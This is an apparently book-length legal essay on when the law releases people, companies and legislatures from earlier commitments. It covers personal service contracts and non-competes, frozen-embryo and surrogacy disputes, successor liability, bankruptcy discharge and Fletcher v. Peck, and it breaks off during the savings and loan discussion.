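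An English judge had earlier refused to stop the actor Edmund Kean from appearing elsewhere, because the court could not make him perform the rest of his contract. In *Lumley v. Wagner* the Lord Chancellor overruled that decision. According to *Cort v. Lassard*, an Oregon case from 1889, he treated the promise to sing and the promise not to sing elsewhere as parts of a single contract, and held that a court could enforce the second even though it could not enforce the first. He hoped that the ban might persuade Wagner to honour the engagement, but she sang at neither theatre that season.

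The decision comes close to doing indirectly what courts refuse to do directly. *Enforcement In The United States Of Negative Promises*, an older American treatise excerpt, acknowledges that judges see "a certain anomaly" in this partial remedy but argues that they can exaggerate it. Its proposed test is whether the order gives the employer something worth having without unduly punishing the employee.

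The effect of an order against working for someone else depends largely on what other work the employee can do. An opera singer who has to stay off the London stage for three months can teach or sing abroad. If a court stopped a welder from welding for five years, the welder would probably have to return to the old employer or live on savings. Section 367 of the Restatement therefore rules out such an order if it would leave the employee without another reasonable way to earn a living. It also rules one out if it would probably force people to continue a close working relationship that has broken down. American courts have mostly reserved these orders for performers and athletes whose talents are hard to replace.

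### California's seven-year limit

California also bars an employer from enforcing a personal service contract against an employee more than seven years after the work begins (Labor Code § 2855). Courts would not order the employee to work in any case, so the limit mainly ends the employer's other remedies. After seven years, the employee can join a competitor without owing damages or facing an order like the one against Wagner.

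The actress Olivia de Havilland signed with Warner Bros. in 1936 for one year, with options that let the studio extend the contract for six more. When she turned down a role, the studio suspended her without pay and added the lost time to the end of the contract. By 1943 the suspensions totaled roughly six months, and Warner Bros. said she still owed it that time.

In *De Havilland v. Warner Bros. Pictures* (1944), a California appeal court held that the state's seven-year limit on personal service contracts meant seven calendar years, however much of that time the actress Olivia de Havilland had spent working. It also held that she could not waive the limit in advance, because the legislature had enacted it for the public's benefit. The studio wanted to count only time spent working, which would have let it keep an actor for much longer by offering parts that the actor was sure to refuse.

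The court in de Havilland's case observed that people become more skilled with experience and should have a chance to move to better-paid work. Judges rarely mention change in a person as a reason for ending a contract. But the court was thinking of her value to other studios, and its reasoning did not depend on her having new goals or regretting signing.

The protection is weaker for musicians. Since 1987, a record company has been able to claim damages from a musician who leaves after seven years without delivering all the albums promised. A singer who agreed to make seven albums and has made four can leave, but may owe damages for the other three.

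### Regret, freedom and the duty to perform

Anthony Kronman explained why courts will not order someone to work by distinguishing people who misjudged the facts from people whose goals have changed. In his 1983 article he argued that someone forced to continue a project they have come to reject may feel trapped by their own earlier decision and lose their self-respect. Damages are easier to bear, because people can pay for a project without taking part in it. *Self-Paternalism in the Marketplace* (Kuklin, 1992) lists personal integrity among the grounds on which Kronman defended paternalism in contract law, along with economic efficiency, fair distribution and sound judgement.

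Kronman's argument works well for a missionary who loses their faith halfway through a five-year posting. It does not explain why the court could not order Wagner to sing, when she had left for more money. Courts do not ask employees why they are leaving. Kronman could reply that judges cannot reliably tell a lost faith from a better offer, so the law has to protect people who leave for either reason. But then the rule also protects many people who have lost none of their integrity.

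Dagan and Heller offer a broader reason. They generally prefer damages because these leave people freer to change their plans, and they think this freedom matters more in employment than in most contracts because work is one of the ways people shape their lives. Similarly, the law lets co-owners of land suspend their right to sell or divide the property only for a limited time.

Dagan and Heller insist that none of this requires the later self to be a different person from the one who signed. In their view, planning only makes sense if the person who makes a plan is the one who will live with it. To them, the teacher who signed in August and wants to leave in January is the same person throughout, with a continuing interest in being able to change course.

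Dagan and Heller also do not base their argument on people's poor foresight, which was central to Thomas Jackson's explanation of bankruptcy discharge. Contract law enforces plenty of bad gambles, so poor foresight cannot explain why employment is different. Even if people could predict perfectly how they would feel in ten years, Dagan and Heller would still not let them sign away control of their working lives.

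The drawback is that workers cannot sell a firm promise to stay. Suppose a hospital would spend $40,000 training a nurse if it could be certain of keeping her for three years. Without that certainty, it may spend nothing, and she would not get the training. The legal scholar Christopher Wonnell argues that the rule weakens employees for this reason and that it is paternalistic. Holmes had made a similar point about farm workers.

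Dagan and Heller accept this drawback but deny that the approach is paternalistic. They say that contract law exists to increase people's control over their lives, so it has no reason to enforce a contract that takes too much of that control away. This does not fully answer Wonnell. The nurse may regard a binding three-year promise as the best way to get the career she wants, and they have to explain why her later wish to leave should count for more than her original choice. They concede that no formula can settle how far a person may bind themselves.

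Kuklin's idea of self-paternalism, which means restricting your own choices for your own good, suggests another reply. Kuklin writes about shoppers, but workers could have the same motive. Someone who knows they might sign anything when they badly need a job could sensibly vote for a law that makes part of the contract unenforceable. But, as Kuklin recognises for consumer laws, such a law also restricts people who did not want it, and the nurse may be one of them.

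According to Dagan and Heller, Seana Shiffrin holds that people who make a promise transfer to the other person their right to act otherwise. The teacher who promised to stay until June therefore has no right to leave in January unless the school releases her. On this view, breaking the promise is much like taking someone else's property, and paying for it afterwards does not make it right.

Dagan and Heller reply that a contract creates new rights instead of transferring old ones, so the law can decide how strong those rights should be. They also cite a 2019 study by Sergio Mittlaender in which most people did not regard breaking a contract as immoral if the other side received compensation. Shiffrin could say that most people are mistaken about this. In any case, her account concerns the teacher's duty, and the teacher may have a duty to stay even if a court would be wrong to force her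 to.

### The case for ordering some people to perform

Krawiec and Oman (2025) argue in *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* that courts should sometimes order people to do work they have promised to do. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the proposal as covering "a quite limited set" of contracts.

A schoolteacher who breaks a contract is a weak candidate for a court order enforcing it. Damages will probably compensate the school well enough, and the school is unlikely to have invested much in that particular teacher. Many teachers also sign without a lawyer and have little experience of negotiating contracts. A pop star is a better candidate, because a record company may have spent millions on promoting one singer, cannot easily prove what it has lost, and negotiated with the singer's own lawyers.

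Such an order might not result in the singer having to perform for the old company. Suppose she would earn $3 million more with a new company, and the old company expects to make $1 million from keeping her. They would both gain if she paid the old company $2 million to let her go. The order would mainly give the old company more bargaining power. But if the two sides could not agree on a price, the singer would have to perform or risk jail. In a published response, Telman (2025) finds the case for a careful expansion of such orders convincing but criticizes some of the details.

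Any such reform would have to be compatible with the Thirteenth Amendment. Oman's 2009 article *Specific Performance and the Thirteenth Amendment* had already disputed the common belief that the Amendment forbids every order to perform personal services. The Supreme Court's decisions give Oman's argument some support. *Bailey* and *Pollock* both concerned poor labourers, small debts and criminal penalties, and neither involved a court order to carry out a contract. In *Bailey* the Court also excluded from its ruling sailors, who it had earlier decided could be held to their contracts, and workers who abandon their posts in extreme circumstances.

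Other passages count against Oman, such as Jackson's statement in *Pollock* that a state may not command involuntary servitude "even if it was voluntarily contracted for". The dispute depends on what servitude means. In Clark's case, Holman thought that service became involuntary once she no longer wished to give it, a test that would apply to a rich singer as much as to a maid. Oman needs a narrower meaning, under which a well-advised performer with a short engagement is not in servitude. Courts do not have to choose between these meanings while § 367 remains the rule.

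### Non-compete clauses

Many employers now use a version of Wagner's second promise, the non-compete clause, which forbids an employee to work for a competitor or start a competing business. Unlike Wagner's promise, it usually applies for some time after the contract has ended, even if the employee has done everything they agreed to do.

Many American states enforce non-compete clauses if they are reasonable in length, area and the kinds of work they cover. Some refuse to enforce them against low-paid workers, and California refuses to enforce nearly all of them. Dagan and Heller consider the reasonable ones a difficult case. An employee may have received higher pay or valuable training in return for signing, but the clause can later keep them out of their own profession.

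In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, issued a rule that would have banned almost all non-compete clauses. The agency estimated that these clauses bound about 30 million people, or one worker in five. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect. In September 2025, under new leadership, the agency dropped its appeal, though it said it would still challenge particular employers. This leaves the states to decide whether to ban non-competes more broadly.

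Florida law has moved in employers' favour. Its CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, allows non-compete clauses of up to four years for employees who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. The employer must tell the employee in writing that they have a right to consult a lawyer and give them at least seven days to consider the offer. Health care practitioners are exempt.

If the employee later joins a competitor, a court must normally issue an order to stop them. It can lift the order only if the employee or the new employer proves one of a few defences with strong evidence. Under the older approach, judges had more freedom to weigh the hardship to the employee. The Act also provides for garden leave, in which an employee who resigns remains on salary for up to four years but cannot work for anyone else without permission. It does not require employers to pay former employees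 who are bound by a non-compete clause.

In 2008, Oregon banned noncompete clauses for most hourly workers. *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, by Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr (2022), compared Oregon's hourly workers with similar workers in other states before and after the ban. The paper estimated that the ban raised hourly wages by 2 to 3 percent on average and also increased how often people changed jobs.

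That average includes many workers who had never signed a non-compete clause. If all the benefit went to those who had signed one, their wages would have risen by 14 to 21 percent, but the researchers think the true figure is lower because the ban probably helped other workers too. This fits Jackson's claim in *Pollock* that holding some workers in their jobs lowers pay for the rest. The wage increase is weaker evidence about Florida's law, which covers highly paid people with more power to negotiate. It also doesn't show whether employers cut back on training, which was Wonnell's concern.

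### Charging workers for leaving

An employer can also charge an employee for leaving. Suppose a pet-grooming chain trains a new employee for a month and has her sign a promise to pay $5,000 if she leaves within two years. She is free to resign, and no court will stop her from working elsewhere. But if she earns $600 a week and has no savings, the charge may keep her in the job as effectively as a non-compete clause would. Holmes's remark that liability for money also pushes people to keep their promises applies to her.

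Contract law already provides some protection. Courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the employer's loss, but not if it is a penalty. If the training was worth $800, the groomer could probably defeat a claim for $5,000. But she would have to know the rule and be willing to go to court, and many people in her position would pay the money or stay in the job instead.

California has gone further with AB 692, which prohibits most contract terms that require workers to pay an employer, training provider or debt collector for leaving a job. The law applies to contracts signed on or after 1 January 2026. A worker can recover their actual losses or $5,000, whichever is more. Employers can still ask workers to repay the cost of a qualification that is useful elsewhere and that the job did not require, if the employer meets the law's conditions.

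New York's governor signed a similar law, the Trapped at Work Act, in December 2025. An amendment early in 2026 widened its exceptions and postponed its start to 19 December 2026. Employers will face fines of $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation.

California's law also allows repayable signing bonuses. The repayment terms must be in a separate document, and the worker must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The worker must also be allowed to receive the bonus at the end of the agreed period, when it no longer has to be repaid. That period cannot exceed two years. The amount owed must shrink as time passes, and the employer cannot charge interest. An engineer who takes a $20,000 bonus with a two-year period and resigns after fifteen months would owe $7,500, but she would owe nothing if the company laid her off.

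## Agreements about embryos, surrogacy and marriage

Judge Holman freed Mary Clark because of what she wanted when she came to court, but he left her contract standing. Since the 1980s, some American courts have gone further in family cases, refusing to give an agreement any effect because one party no longer agrees to it. Matsumura calls their reasoning the "different selves rationale".

Most of these cases concern in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic combines eggs and sperm in a laboratory and places one or more of the resulting embryos in the womb. Clinics often freeze the spare embryos, which can outlast the marriage. Before treatment, clinics ask couples what should happen to the embryos after a death or a separation.

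### Seven consent forms

Cowin's opinion in *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000), a Massachusetts case, concerns a couple who married in 1977. The wife lost both fallopian tubes because of two ectopic pregnancies, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. Between 1988 and 1991 the couple signed seven consent forms, one before each egg retrieval. The printed form let them choose to donate or destroy spare embryos. On the first form, the wife wrote that if they separated, the embryos should be returned to her for implantation, and the husband signed it. He signed the later forms blank, and she then filled in much the same words.

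The wife gave birth to twins in 1992. Three years later she had another embryo implanted without telling her husband, who found out from an insurance notice. She did not become pregnant. The marriage was already failing, and he filed for divorce. He asked a court to stop her from using the one remaining vial, which held four embryos.

The state's highest court had several ordinary reasons to refuse to enforce the form. The form was meant to guide the clinic, not to settle a dispute between the spouses. It set no time limit, and it mentioned separation but not divorce. The husband had also signed it before his wife filled it in. Those reasons were enough to decide the case, but Justice Cowin added that the court would not enforce even a clear agreement if doing so forced one spouse to become a parent against their will.

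Cowin based this rule on existing Massachusetts law. The state had abolished lawsuits over broken promises to marry, and a mother could not agree to give up a child for adoption until the fourth day after the birth. Cowin concluded that agreements to become a spouse or a parent should not bind people who "subsequently reconsider their decisions". In a footnote, Cowin left open whether the court would enforce an agreement to destroy embryos or donate them.

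### A right to change one's mind

In New Jersey the next year, it was the wife who did not want another child and wanted to discard the couple's seven frozen embryos. Her former husband, a Catholic, wanted her to use them or give them to an infertile couple. He said they had agreed on this before treatment, which she denied. Poritz (2001), in *J.B. v. M.B.*, held that only a clear written agreement could have settled the matter, and the couple had none.

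Chief Justice Poritz also announced a rule for couples who do have an agreement, under which either partner may change their mind until the embryos are used or destroyed. If they then disagree, a court weighs their interests, and the partner who does not want to be a parent will ordinarily win. The husband could still father other children, but the wife could not undo the birth of a child. The court left open what should happen if one partner had become infertile, though two justices wrote that such a person might well win.

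The Supreme Court of Iowa went further in *In re the Marriage of Witten* (2003). Tamera and Trip Witten had seventeen embryos in storage when they divorced. Tamera wanted to use them. Trip objected, though he was willing to donate them to another couple. Justice Ternus held that nobody could use, donate or destroy the embryos unless both of them agreed at the time. Until then the embryos would stay frozen, and whoever opposed destroying them would pay for storage. She declined to weigh the couple's interests, as New Jersey does, because that would have let a judge make the decision for them.

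Ternus relied on the legal scholar Carl Coleman, who argued that people are entitled to make such decisions according to their "contemporaneous wishes, values, and beliefs". The opinion also cites a study of 41 couples who recorded a choice about their embryos before treatment and again afterwards. Only 12 made the same choice both times. The sample is small, however, and the study counts decisions that couples made together, so it does not measure how often only one partner changes their mind.

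The Iowa Supreme Court did not need such a broad rule to decide the case. The Wittens had signed a storage agreement that allowed the clinic to release their embryos only with both spouses' signatures. The trial judge had reached the same result by enforcing that agreement.

### Holding couples to the form

New York took the opposite approach in *Kass v. Kass* (1998), in an opinion by Kaye. In May 1993 Maureen and Steven Kass signed forms that gave their spare embryos to research if they could not agree on what to do with them. Doctors froze five embryos. Maureen's sister had offered to be a surrogate but withdrew after the first attempt failed. The couple decided to divorce, and on 7 June they signed an informal agreement that confirmed the choice they had made in the forms. Three weeks later Maureen wrote to the hospital to object. She had been through five egg retrievals and said the embryos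 were her only chance of becoming a genetic mother.

The court sent the embryos to research. Chief Judge Kaye accepted that freezing allows "time for minds, and circumstances, to change", but saw this as a reason to enforce the agreement. An advance agreement would have little purpose if it bound only couples who still agreed. A couple could revise it only if both partners consented.

A form can also contain its own release. In a later New York case (summarised in New York Appellate Digest, 2018), the couple had signed a form that let them withdraw their consent "at any time". The court allowed the husband to revoke his, which both enforced the agreement and respected his change of mind. Colorado also starts from what the couple agreed. According to Colorado Lawyer's *Disposition of Pre-Embryos upon Dissolution of Marriage in Colorado*, four justices of the state's supreme court chose that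 approach in *Rooks*, a split decision.

### Arizona's statute

Arizona changed its law because legislators objected to a possible result of enforcing these forms. *A Push for Personhood Under a New Guise* (2020) traces the change to a dispute in which a family judge ordered a couple's embryos donated to a third party, although the woman, Ruby Torres, wanted to use them. Senator Nancy Barto introduced a bill to prevent similar rulings, and the governor signed it in April 2018.

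Under Arizona's § 25-318.03, a divorce court must award embryos to the spouse who intends to let them "develop to birth". If both spouses intend this and both are genetic parents, the court must choose whatever gives the embryos the best chance of developing to birth. The spouse who isn't awarded the embryos has no parental responsibilities for a resulting child unless they agree to them. AAAA's *Arizona Married Couples Lose Control of Their Embryos* (2019), a commentary from an association of adoption and fertility lawyers, objects that courts must disregard what the couple agreed in writing.

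The statute therefore also releases some people from their agreements. Someone who agreed to donate the embryos to research can change their mind and try to have a child, but someone who agreed to let their partner use them cannot back out. Even someone who never agreed cannot stop their partner from using them. This is because the statute is meant to protect embryos rather than people who have changed. Torres did not benefit from it. An appeal court ruled for her in 2019, but in 2020 the Arizona Supreme Court held that the couple's agreement required donation.

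In 2026, four Arizona legislators proposed a bill to repeal and replace the statute, *human embryos; disposition* (Arizona House of Representatives, 2026). Couples elsewhere are still litigating over embryos. In October, ABC News' *Couple who split after undergoing IVF go to court over 2nd embryo* (2026) reported on Adam Rubin and Erin Millender, who were fighting over a frozen embryo during their divorce.

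### Surrogates and broken engagements

New Jersey's rule on embryos drew on the state's best-known surrogacy case, *Baby M* (1988). In return for $10,000, a woman agreed to conceive a child by artificial insemination, carry it and give it up to the father and his wife. She handed over the baby, then changed her mind and fled with the child. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that the contract could not end her rights as a mother. According to Poritz's summary of the decision, the contract conflicted with laws against paying for adoptions and laws that let a parent withdraw consent to a private adoption.

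The *Baby M* court also said that any decision a surrogate makes before the birth is, in the most important sense, uninformed. Some scholars went further and argued that pregnancy can change a woman so deeply that an agreement she signed beforehand cannot bind the mother she has become. The court's claim is easier to defend, because it relies only on the fact that she has not yet met the child. In Massachusetts, a surrogacy agreement had to give the mother a reasonable time after the birth to change her mind.

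The surrogate in *Baby M* was the child's genetic mother. In 2012 an evenly divided New Jersey Supreme Court left in place a ruling that protected another surrogate's parental rights, according to *Protecting surrogate mother's right to change her mind* (Singer, 2012). Since 2018 the state has enforced agreements with surrogates who have no genetic link to the child, under certain conditions.

People could once sue for damages when a fiancé broke a promise to marry. Massachusetts and New Jersey abolished those lawsuits, so a broken engagement there is not a breach of contract. Iowa still allowed them when its Supreme Court decided *Witten*, but only for money. No court would order anyone to marry, much as courts won't order an employee who quits to return to work.

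### Matsumura's critique

In Matsumura's view, courts have confused the question of how central a choice is to someone's life with the question of whether the person who made it still exists. The husband in *A.Z.* first agreed that his wife could use the embryos and later decided that she could not. Both decisions were about whether he would have more children, so the importance of the subject is no reason to prefer one to the other.

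Coleman's argument has the same problem. Coleman suggested that an earlier decision about embryos may come to seem like that of a "completely different person", and wanted to spare people years of guilt and regret. But people regret their own decisions, so the harm Coleman feared exists only if the person who signed the agreement is the same person who later suffers.

Matsumura disputes the argument that the later wish is preferable because it rests on more information. Contract law, he replies, constantly holds people to decisions they made without knowing everything, and the later wish may change as well. Norma McCorvey, the "Roe" whose 1973 case *Roe v. Wade* established a right to abortion, campaigned against abortion after a religious conversion in 1995, and in 2003 she asked a court to reopen the case. A judgment gives lasting effect to what someone wants on one particular day. In *J.B.*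 the court allowed the destruction of the embryos, after which neither partner could have reconsidered.

Iowa's rule partly avoids this objection, since keeping the embryos frozen leaves both choices open. But Tamera Witten was thirty-six and had a history of fertility problems, so waiting for Trip to change his mind was not much better for her than losing.

Courts more easily honor an earlier wish when nobody is left to contradict it. In *Kerala HC grants relief to woman denied use of frozen embryos*, Thomas describes a 43-year-old widow in India whose hospital would not let her use embryos she and her husband had stored. The court granted her relief because her husband had clearly intended the embryos to be used.

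Matsumura also doubts that courts can confine the reasoning to embryos. A Pennsylvania court had already refused to enforce a couple's agreement to raise their children as Jews, citing the freedom "to change one's convictions". In 2004 the Massachusetts court refused to enforce a woman's agreement to help raise her former partner's child. If these people were free to reconsider, someone who has lost interest in a career arguably should be too. A review of regret studies found that people were more likely to regret decisions about education and work than about romance or family.

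The constitutional right to reproduce does not justify releasing people from these agreements either. People sign away their right to a jury trial whenever they agree to arbitration, and many choose sterilisation, which is hard to reverse. If people could escape a contract because they had changed, a convict might also object to being punished for what an earlier self did.

Matsumura then offers a different account of the person, called narrative identity, in which people make themselves who they are by fitting their past and their plans into one life story. A participant in a psychological study said they were not the same person as five years earlier, because they had become a Christian, but they described the change as part of their own life. Matsumura concludes that most healthy people absorb even large changes in this way, contrary to Kronman's picture of a convert whose old goals have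 become foreign. People with severe dementia are among the exceptions. The philosopher Galen Strawson denies that everyone experiences life as a story, though Matsumura doubts that many people experience it differently.

This account also gives Matsumura a positive reason to enforce agreements. People want to plan for their future selves, and many of those plans require a partner. If either partner can reconsider at any time, each can veto the other's plans.

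Matsumura's argument from narrative identity is less convincing than the criticism of the different selves rationale. A man who became a father against his will might fit that into his life story quite well, and a court might still have wronged him. But the criticism does not depend on narrative identity. It assumes only that courts should give some reason for siding with the later wish, and such a reason is hard to find in these opinions.

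Matsumura concludes that courts need a different reason for refusing to enforce such agreements, but does not argue that they should enforce all of them. The usual defences still apply, and a judge may have no acceptable way to enforce some promises, such as a surrogate's promise not to have an abortion.

### A right not to be made a parent

Cowin, Poritz and Ternus never wrote that a spouse who signed an agreement and later objected to it had become a different person. That idea came from Coleman, and Matsumura reads it into the opinions, while acknowledging that the judges were also uneasy about the remedies. *A.Z.* suggests another explanation, because Cowin's stated concern there was that a court should not force anyone to become a parent. That concern applies equally to someone who has changed completely and someone who had doubts all along.

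A right of this kind explains most of the results. It supports the decisions in *A.Z.* and *J.B.* and is consistent with *Kass*, because sending embryos to research doesn't make anyone a parent. Like the rule against ordering a teacher back to work, it doesn't depend on any theory of identity.

Matsumura's point about waiver still raises the question of why a husband can't give up his right not to become a father in advance, when people can give up a jury trial that way. The best reply is that some acts require consent at the time they take place. Someone who has promised to marry in June can still refuse at the ceremony, and a patient who has signed a consent form can still refuse surgery on the day. Their right to refuse doesn't depend on having become a different person. Adoption rules are similar, since a mother can bind herself once the child is born and she knows what she is giving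 up.

But the comparison is imperfect, because marriage and surgery require something further from the person who objects. The husband in *A.Z.* had already provided his sperm, and his wife would have carried any pregnancy. He could still avoid having another genetic child and taking on the duties of a legal parent. A statute like Arizona's can remove those duties, but the genetic parent would still know that the child exists, which Poritz thought could have lifelong emotional effects.

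The right also does not support everything the courts have said. Under Iowa's rule, Maureen Kass could have kept her embryos out of research indefinitely, although research would not have made her a parent. Trip Witten was willing to let strangers raise his genetic child but objected to Tamera doing so. Iowa's rule protects a change of mind for its own sake, so Matsumura's critique still applies to it.

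New Jersey left open the hardest case, in which the embryos are one partner's only chance of a genetic child. Suppose a woman is about to have cancer treatment that will leave her infertile. Her partner agrees in writing that she may use their embryos whatever happens between them, so she fertilises all her eggs with his sperm instead of a donor's. They separate, and he refuses. If his right not to become a parent is absolute, she has lost that chance by relying on his promise. ABA Journal's *Arizona law determines fate of frozen embryos in divorce cases* reports that courts usually side with the person who does not want to be a parent, but have sometimes ruled the other way when the embryos were someone's only chance.

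Those exceptions seem right where the promise was clear and the woman gave up an alternative because of it. In employment cases, courts can usually compromise by awarding damages instead of ordering performance. A partner who backed out of an agreement about embryos could likewise pay for another round of IVF. That would be reasonable compensation for someone who is still fertile, but worth very little to a woman who has no eggs left.

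## Companies and states whose leaders change

A company can replace everyone who agreed to a contract and still be bound by it. Suppose a furniture company signs a ten-year lease on a warehouse. Three years later the founders sell all their shares, and the new owners appoint directors who want to make software and have no use for a warehouse. The company still owes the rent, because the tenant is the company, not its founders.

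Someone who buys a company's stock gets the whole company, including its liabilities, as the Indiana Supreme Court explained in *New Nello Operating Co., LLC v. CompressAir* (2021). The successor in a statutory merger also becomes liable for what its predecessor owed, according to the State Bar of Michigan.

Owners can replace a board in an afternoon, so if a new board could cancel the lease, the founders could have appointed one the first time the rent seemed too high. Individuals cannot get out of their commitments so easily. An adult cannot become a minor again to escape a purchase, and a bankrupt person has to hand over property to be rid of debts.

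Unlike a person of forty who regrets a contract signed at thirty, the new owners also had a chance to protect themselves. If the lease was going to cost $400,000 more than the warehouse was worth to them, they could have offered $400,000 less for the shares, so that the founders paid for their own bad decision.

Some contracts with companies contain a change-of-control clause because the other party, such as a landlord, may care who runs the company. The clause typically lets the other party end the contract if the company gets new owners, but it does not give the company a right to leave.

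### Buying a business without its debts

A buyer who wants a company's business but not its lease can buy its assets instead of its shares. The seller keeps its debts, and the buyer is normally not liable for them. American courts recognise four exceptions to this rule, all of which came up in a dispute over rubber boots.

West, in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability in U.S. Distressed Asset Purchase Transactions*, describes a landlord's suit against two companies that bought its tenant's assets. Hunter Boots, the British maker of Wellington boots, entered insolvency proceedings in June 2023. Its American subsidiary rented three floors of offices on West 57th Street in Manhattan. Two companies bought nearly everything the subsidiary owned, with Marc Fisher taking the footwear stock and Authentic Brands the trademarks and domain names. Neither took over the lease. Within a few months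 the subsidiary stopped paying rent, and the landlord sued both buyers for everything due until the end of the term.

A buyer is liable if it has expressly or impliedly assumed the seller's debt. That exception did not help the landlord in *Avamer 57 Fee LLC v. Hunter Boot USA LLC* (New York Supreme Court, 2024) because, as the trial judge noted, both purchase agreements disclaimed the seller's obligations.

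Fraud is another exception. If the subsidiary had secretly sold its stock to a director's brother for a dollar, the landlord would have had a good argument. But there was no sign that the buyers had paid too little or that anyone had hidden the sale.

A court can also find a de facto merger, meaning a sale that has the effect of a merger even though the parties didn't call it one. Typically, the seller's owners receive shares in the buyer, and the seller then dissolves. Hunter's owners had no stake in either buyer, so the landlord apparently conceded that there was no de facto merger.

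That left mere continuation, which applies when the buyer is really the old company in a new form. The trial judge dismissed the case, but a New York appeal court revived it in August 2025. The appeal court considered whether the buyers had taken substantially all the assets, whether the seller had in effect ceased to exist, and whether the name, some of the staff and the business had carried on. It found that the landlord had alleged enough on each point to go to trial, where the buyers may still win.

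West objects that nearly every sale of a whole business has these features. Texas has abolished the mere continuation and de facto merger doctrines by statute. Delaware courts ask whether the same legal entity has continued, which is harder to prove than continuation of the same business.

Indiana also takes a narrower view. Nello Corporation, which made towers for power lines and mobile phones, defaulted on a bank loan of more than $10 million. A private-equity firm bought the bank's rights for about $3.7 million, and a company it had set up then took over Nello's assets, technically through a foreclosure rather than a sale. The new company kept the name, the premises, the senior managers and about 90 percent of the staff. It did not pay CompressAir, a contractor that had installed piping for the old company and won a court judgment for the unpaid balance.

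The Indiana Supreme Court ruled against CompressAir because none of the old shareholders owned any part of the new company. It explained that the de facto merger exception exists to stop the owners of a failing business from leaving creditors unpaid while they run much the same business through a new company. The deal did benefit four Nello managers who together had owned at least 95 percent of its shares, because the new company agreed not to enforce their personal guarantees of the bank loan. But CompressAir was no worse off than if the bank had foreclosed, since the private-equity firm had put the liquidation value of the assets at only $3.1 million and the bank had first claim on them.

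Indiana's test fits the purpose of the exception better than New York's list of features, but it has an odd result. The new Nello owes an old supplier nothing, even though the same managers make the same towers under the same name, while the furniture maker must keep paying its landlord after its owners, directors and product have all changed.

### Why an empty company keeps its debts

A company that cannot pay its debts may go into bankruptcy, but Chapter 7 will not release it from them. The first ground for refusing a discharge in the U.S. Code's *§ 727. Discharge* is that "the debtor is not an individual".

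Suppose the furniture maker owes $2 million, and a Chapter 7 trustee sells everything it owns and pays creditors $500,000. The company still owes $1.5 million but has nothing left. Its shareholders ordinarily do not have to pay its debts, so no one needs a discharge to get on with life. According to a commentary from the American Bankruptcy Institute, people, unlike corporations, are living beings who want to keep living a meaningful life.

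Before 1978, companies could have their debts discharged in liquidation, though they rarely did. Congress ended this to prevent "trafficking in corporate shells", according to the House report quoted in Bloomberg Law's *The Toolbox*. A company with no assets and no debts might still have a familiar name or past tax losses that a buyer would pay for. Few people will want to revive a company that still owes its old debts.

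### Release for a company that carries on

Chapter 11 can release a company from debts even if it stays in business. Its existing managers usually keep running it while it negotiates a plan with its creditors, who vote on the plan. Suppose the furniture maker owes $8 million and would fetch $2 million if a trustee sold it off in pieces, but is worth $5 million as a working business. The plan might give the creditors new loans and shares worth $5 million. Once the court confirms the plan, the discharge ends the remaining $3 million of debt. The old shareholders will probably get nothing, because creditors are normally paid first.

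The main justification for releasing a company from its debts under Chapter 11 is that its creditors do better than they would in a liquidation. The discharge does not depend on whether the managers stay. Chapter 7 denies companies a discharge, and they cannot avoid this by liquidating under Chapter 11 instead. Under § 1141(d)(3) of the Bankruptcy Code, a company receives no discharge if its plan sells off all or substantially all of its property and it then stops doing business.

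In one respect a reorganised company gets a more generous release than a person. An individual who goes through Chapter 11 still owes certain debts, such as those obtained by fraud, but a corporation generally does not. The American Bankruptcy Institute commentary again explains this by saying that people are alive and corporations are not. That is a good reason to give individuals a discharge, but it does little to justify making theirs narrower. A better explanation may be that creditors have already received the value of the reorganised company, so if one old debt survived, the creditor who held it would be taking money from the others.

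### Legislatures and their successors

Unlike a new board, a new legislature can change the law. William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that one Parliament cannot bind the next, because the earlier one would then be superior to the later one, and Parliament has no superior. American judges accept this principle for ordinary legislation. Vermeule and Posner (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue for abandoning it and allowing legislatures to bind their successors within constitutional limits.

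The principle has awkward results when a legislature makes a contract. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold 35 million acres along the Yazoo River to land companies for 1.5 cents an acre (Lewis 2022, *Fletcher v. Peck*). Buyers had allegedly promised legislators shares in the land in return for their votes. In February 1796 a new legislature declared the sale void and ordered officials to expunge it from the state's records.

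By then some of the land had changed hands. In 1803 John Peck sold 15,000 acres of it to Robert Fletcher for $3,000 and promised that no later legislature had impaired the title. Fletcher sued him, arguing that the 1796 law had impaired it. Peck replied that neither he nor the previous owners had known of any bribery when they bought the land.

In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Georgia could not take back land it had already transferred. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a legislature may repeal its predecessor's laws, but held that it cannot undo what people have already done under them. "The past cannot be recalled by the most absolute power", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Contracts Clause*. The Constitution also forbids states to pass laws impairing the obligation of contracts. The Court refused to investigate why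 the legislators had voted as they did.

The bribery made an unusually strong case for letting a new legislature escape an old one's bargain, but doing so would also have harmed later buyers who took no part in the bribery. Congress ended the dispute over the land in 1814 by paying $5 million to acquire it and settle the private claims, according to Syracuse University's *Fletcher v. Peck*.

In 1867 Mississippi gave a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery, for $5,000 up front and $1,000 a year. The next year the state adopted a constitution that banned lotteries, and it later went to court to shut the company down. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), writing that "No legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals." A state therefore cannot sell a permanent exemption from its power to protect the public, although it can sell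 land permanently.

### Changing the law and paying for it

A legislature may be free to change the law but still have to compensate people who had a contract. The leading American example came from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of savings institutions, called thrifts, failed and the federal insurance fund could not afford to pay all their depositors. Regulators persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones.

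Suppose a failing thrift had assets of $100 million and liabilities of $140 million. No sensible buyer would take on the $40 million shortfall, which would also leave the buyer short of the capital reserves the rules required. Regulators therefore promised that buyers could treat the shortfall as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards those reserves. In 1989 Congress prohibited this. Regulators then seized two of the three thrifts that later sued, for failing to meet the reserve requirements.

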